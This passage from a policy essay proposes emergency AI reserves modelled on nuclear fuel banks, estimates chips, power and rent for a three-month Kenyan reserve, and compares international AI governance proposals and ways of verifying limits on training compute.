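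Reserved chips with an open-weight model avoid most of these problems. The owner can switch the system on without asking anyone, and a thief would get weights that are already public. The model would be somewhat worse than the one the country had lost, and the government would have to provide its own model safeguards. Several small countries could share a site to save money, but the host could then keep the site for itself in a crisis.

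A jointly owned developer would give its owners the most control, as Urenco does, but would cost by far the most. It would also have to stay within three months of the leading companies, or its owners would be paying for a model no better than the free ones. Theft would be worse than theft from a reserve of public weights, because staff from every member country might learn how to train a leading model as well as how to run one.

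An AI counterpart could guarantee funding, since lack of money is a common problem. British loan guarantees helped Ukraine buy reactor fuel when the IAEA bank could not have helped. For AI, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. A similar fund could buy a large block of API access in advance at a discount. This would help with high prices but not with an export ban.

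For most countries, reserved chips plus a tested backup contract look like the best combination. Neither requires a supplier to hand over secret weights. The contract provides a better model, but the chips still work if the supplier's government forbids the contract.

### A three-month reserve for Kenya

Kenya has about 57 million people. Suppose 10 million of them use the reserve every day, for 20 exchanges each. If a question and its context take 1,000 tokens and the answer takes 500, the model has to process 200 billion input tokens and generate 100 billion output tokens a day.

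The Chinese developer DeepSeek published operating figures for its service in early 2025. Over 24 hours, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, using an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips. That is about 93 million output tokens per chip per day. Both models have 671 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-5.3. The estimate for Kenya assumes the same output per chip.

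| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average demand | 93 million written tokens per chip per day | 1,080 chips |
| Busiest hours | 2.5 times the average | 2,700 chips |
| Spares | 10% extra | About 3,000 chips, in 375 servers |
| Power | 10.2 kilowatts per server at full load, plus 30% for cooling and other overheads | 5 megawatts |
| Rent for 90 days | $2 per chip per hour, including electricity | $13 million |

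The power is about 0.2% of Kenya's peak demand, which was roughly 2,300 megawatts in 2025. The rent is $1.30 per user for the three months. The same number of tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 at its list price would cost $5.6 million a day, or $504 million over the three months, nearly 40 times the rent. Fable 5.2 is a better model, and a large customer would get a discount. Still, a fund that bought the best models for whole countries would run out of money quickly.

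The $13 million figure holds only if Kenya can find 3,000 chips to rent on the day it loses its supplier, when other countries may be looking too. Reserving them all year would cost $53 million. Buying the servers at an assumed $300,000 each would cost about $112 million, three quarters of what the IAEA bank cost, and the chips would lose most of their value within about five years. A sensible owner would use the chips every day, for university research or routine government work, and interrupt that work in an emergency. DeepSeek does something similar at night, moving chips from its public service to research.

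The result depends heavily on how people use the model. If 1% of the users ran AI agents that each wrote a million tokens a day, they would double the total. A government could limit the reserve to 500,000 people in essential jobs, such as nurses and benefits staff. At 20 exchanges a day each, they would need only 150 chips in 19 servers, which would rent for about $650,000. Almost any country could afford a reserve of that size, and most would find it far more useful than three reloads of reactor fuel.

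### What existing proposals offer and demand

Several proposals would trade access to AI for some kind of restraint. Most predate the June order, and they treat access as a benefit that members earn. They include much less on what happens when a supplier withdraws it.

The closest AI counterpart to a fuel bank is the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues suggest, modelled partly on the IAEA bank. It would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and distributes it to countries the market serves badly. It could set fair prices, adapt models to local languages and help pay for education and infrastructure. More speculatively, membership could be a reward for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that lack of access is only one obstacle for poorer countries, and that models good enough to defend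 against dangerous AI may be dangerous themselves. They therefore suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would make access depend on how well a state regulates AI. An International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and could stop exporting AI chips to it. The United States can similarly bar a country's airlines if the country doesn't meet international aviation safety standards. A certified state would escape the trade restrictions and could train any model it liked under its own regulator, but no company would have to sell it anything. The paper assigns the sharing of safe AI to the new organization or a separate one, but doesn't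 specify a guarantee.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Its members would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits, and keep high-risk systems from outsiders. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, dedicated computing capacity for running them, training for local staff, and cash. The dedicated capacity resembles the reserve in the Kenyan example. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips or weights, so the benefits have to be useful to members but hard to keep after leaving. The easiest way to do this is to provide services that the supplier can switch off. But members that broke the rules could lose both hardware and software, so a member would have to trust the club to judge it fairly.

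*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes "NPT+", the version most explicitly modelled on the nuclear regime. A few powers would develop the technology under agreed norms, and everyone else would get economic compensation for going without it, perhaps including API access. NPT+ would need less intrusive inspection than a ban on development because the leading powers could continue much as before, but that also makes it the least equal of these bargains. Hatz reports the criticism, also made of the nuclear regime, that such supplier clubs can divide the world into permanent tiers.

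*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, puts more weight on what poorer countries would receive. The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Fuel suppliers never managed to combine technology transfer with non-proliferation, because customers most wanted the technology that suppliers most wanted to keep. Combining them may be easier for AI, since an engineer can learn a great deal by adapting a modest open-weight model, but it gets harder as the skills approach those needed to train a leading model.

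| Proposal | What states would get | What they would have to do | Promise of supply after a cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' Collaborative | Advanced AI at fair prices, with training and infrastructure | Possibly accept regulation or military limits | No |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Freedom from trade restrictions | Regulate AI to an international standard | No |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | A choice of access, computing capacity, skills or cash | Regulate AI and help keep it from outsiders | No, and rule-breakers risk losing access |
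| Emery-Xu and colleagues' NPT+ | Compensation, perhaps through APIs | Go without the underlying technology | No |
| Adan and colleagues' framework | Money, technology and skills | Prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities | None specified |

The American think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute". This is the old argument for supplying reactor fuel, but without a backup supply like the fuel bank. The argument was more persuasive before the June order.

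### Britain's Manchester Compact

Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that people working on AI outside the United States were in a "major panic" after the order and urged their governments to act. AI was not then a priority for Burnham, who was about to become Britain's prime minister.

By November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office had announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The document lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also be a force for good, "built for science and medicine", and kept away from bad actors.

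None of the four guardrails obliges a supplier to keep serving a foreign customer. Britain offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could help a government test a model before relying on it. Europe's gigafactories would provide computing capacity but no right to use anyone's model, and the commitments Anthropic made to end the June order were to the US government. The G20 could still add an access clause before it agrees on a compact. A modest clause might require governments to give allied customers 30 days' notice of a cut-off, with an exception for emergencies, though the United States would presumably have used that exception in June.

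### Could a reserve ask states not to train their own models?

Most countries would lose nothing immediately by promising never to train a leading AI model, because they can't afford to train one. Such promises would be easy to get and worth little. The governments whose promises would matter more, such as South Korea's and India's, are already paying for national models. By promising the same, they would give up skills, industry and a backup in case foreign models are cut off, in return for access they can mostly buy today.

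The leading powers are unlikely to set an example of restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If an AI bank required its users to give up training models while the United States and China continued, it would repeat the condition that importing countries rejected for nuclear fuel.

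A jointly owned developer has a better chance. Because they owned the plants and had a veto, the governments behind Urenco agreed not to use centrifuges commercially outside their partnership. Members of an AI consortium could likewise agree to train their largest models only together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several treaty proposals that go further and would allow training above a certain scale only in a joint international laboratory, much as the planners of 1946 wanted for enrichment.

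*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would apply restraint to everyone. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while people could keep using current, safe AI. This is fairer than asking only the customers to stop, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, also pairs restraint with "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. That phrase is in the preamble, so it would give a country cut off by its supplier very little to rely on.

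Customers could ask for a release clause that ended the promise if their supply failed for more than, say, 60 days. Suppliers could accept this fairly safely, because a country that hadn't trained a large model for five years would need a long time to find the chips and engineers.

### How inspectors might check the promise

A treaty first has to define which training it forbids. Most proposals limit the number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The limits in Scholefield and colleagues' review vary by a factor of 10,000, from 10^21 FLOP in Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposed treaty to 10^25 in the campaign group PauseAI's proposal. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty uses 10^23, and Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24.

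The Kenyan reserve shows why the choice of limit matters. A chip of the kind DeepSeek used can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the reserve's 3,000 chips could do 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second. The table shows how long the chips would take to reach each limit if Kenya stopped using them to answer questions and used them all for training.

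| Limit | Source | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | 14 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Bilge | 23 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Trager and colleagues | 10 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI, and the EU's threshold for extra duties | 96 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order | 2.6 years |

A reserve built only to run a model could therefore break most of these limits within its three months of emergency use. The resulting model wouldn't be a leading one by 2026 standards, because the largest training runs use well over 10^26 FLOP. Even so, inspectors couldn't treat the site as harmless in the way they can treat a power station with no enrichment plant nearby. Belfield proposes an "NPT for AI" that would let only states with certified regulation import advanced chips, but this would reward states for complying by giving them equipment they could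 use to break the rules.

A very low limit would also forbid work that customers need. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so adapting a 320-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens of local-language text would take up to 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, almost twice Miotti and Wasil's limit. (It would take less if the model used only some of its parameters for each token.) The higher limits would allow this work, but would also allow someone to fine-tune a downloaded model for attacks.

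To enforce a limit, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are doing. Scher and colleagues rely on both. Finding the chips is easier, because few companies make them and inspectors could compare sales records with what they count in each data centre, though smuggling has already made those records incomplete. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's methods might apply to AI. Declarations, site visits and seals seem likely to carry over fairly well. Material accounting is harder to copy, because a missing kilogram of uranium leaves a gap in the records, while a chip used for a month of forbidden training is still there and looks the same as one that spent the month answering questions.

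Software on the chips could report what they were running, although O'Keefe notes that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-resourced adversary. A cruder method that might work for a reserve is to allow only slow connections between servers, which an inspector could verify by checking the cables. Training a large model normally requires many servers to exchange data very quickly, but GLM-5.3 fits on one server with eight chips, so each server could still run it separately. DeepSeek achieved its throughput by spreading its models over many servers with fast links, so without such links Kenya would need more chips to serve the same number of people. Slow links would also only delay training, since developers have already trained smaller models over ordinary internet connections.

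*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions because states may not sign what they can't verify. A promise not to train models is especially hard to verify because a state could break it by renting chips abroad under a company's name. Cloud providers would have to identify such customers and report large computing jobs, so the states that host data centres would also need to take part.

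The limit on training compute would also have to fall over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from 2022 and 2023 that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which leave the number of operations unchanged, and the rest comes from better algorithms, which reduce it. If better algorithms halved that number in two years, a model that needs 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP today would then need 7.5 × 10^25, and a state could build it without breaking a promise to stay below 10^26. Scholefield and colleagues report suggestions to revise the limits every year, or as often as every couple of months. The 20% line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium has never needed such revisions, because the physics of uranium doesn't change.

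An institution would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and the states that had given up training would want a vote in it. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA guarantees Board seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would give the suppliers a permanent say in how much training their customers could do.
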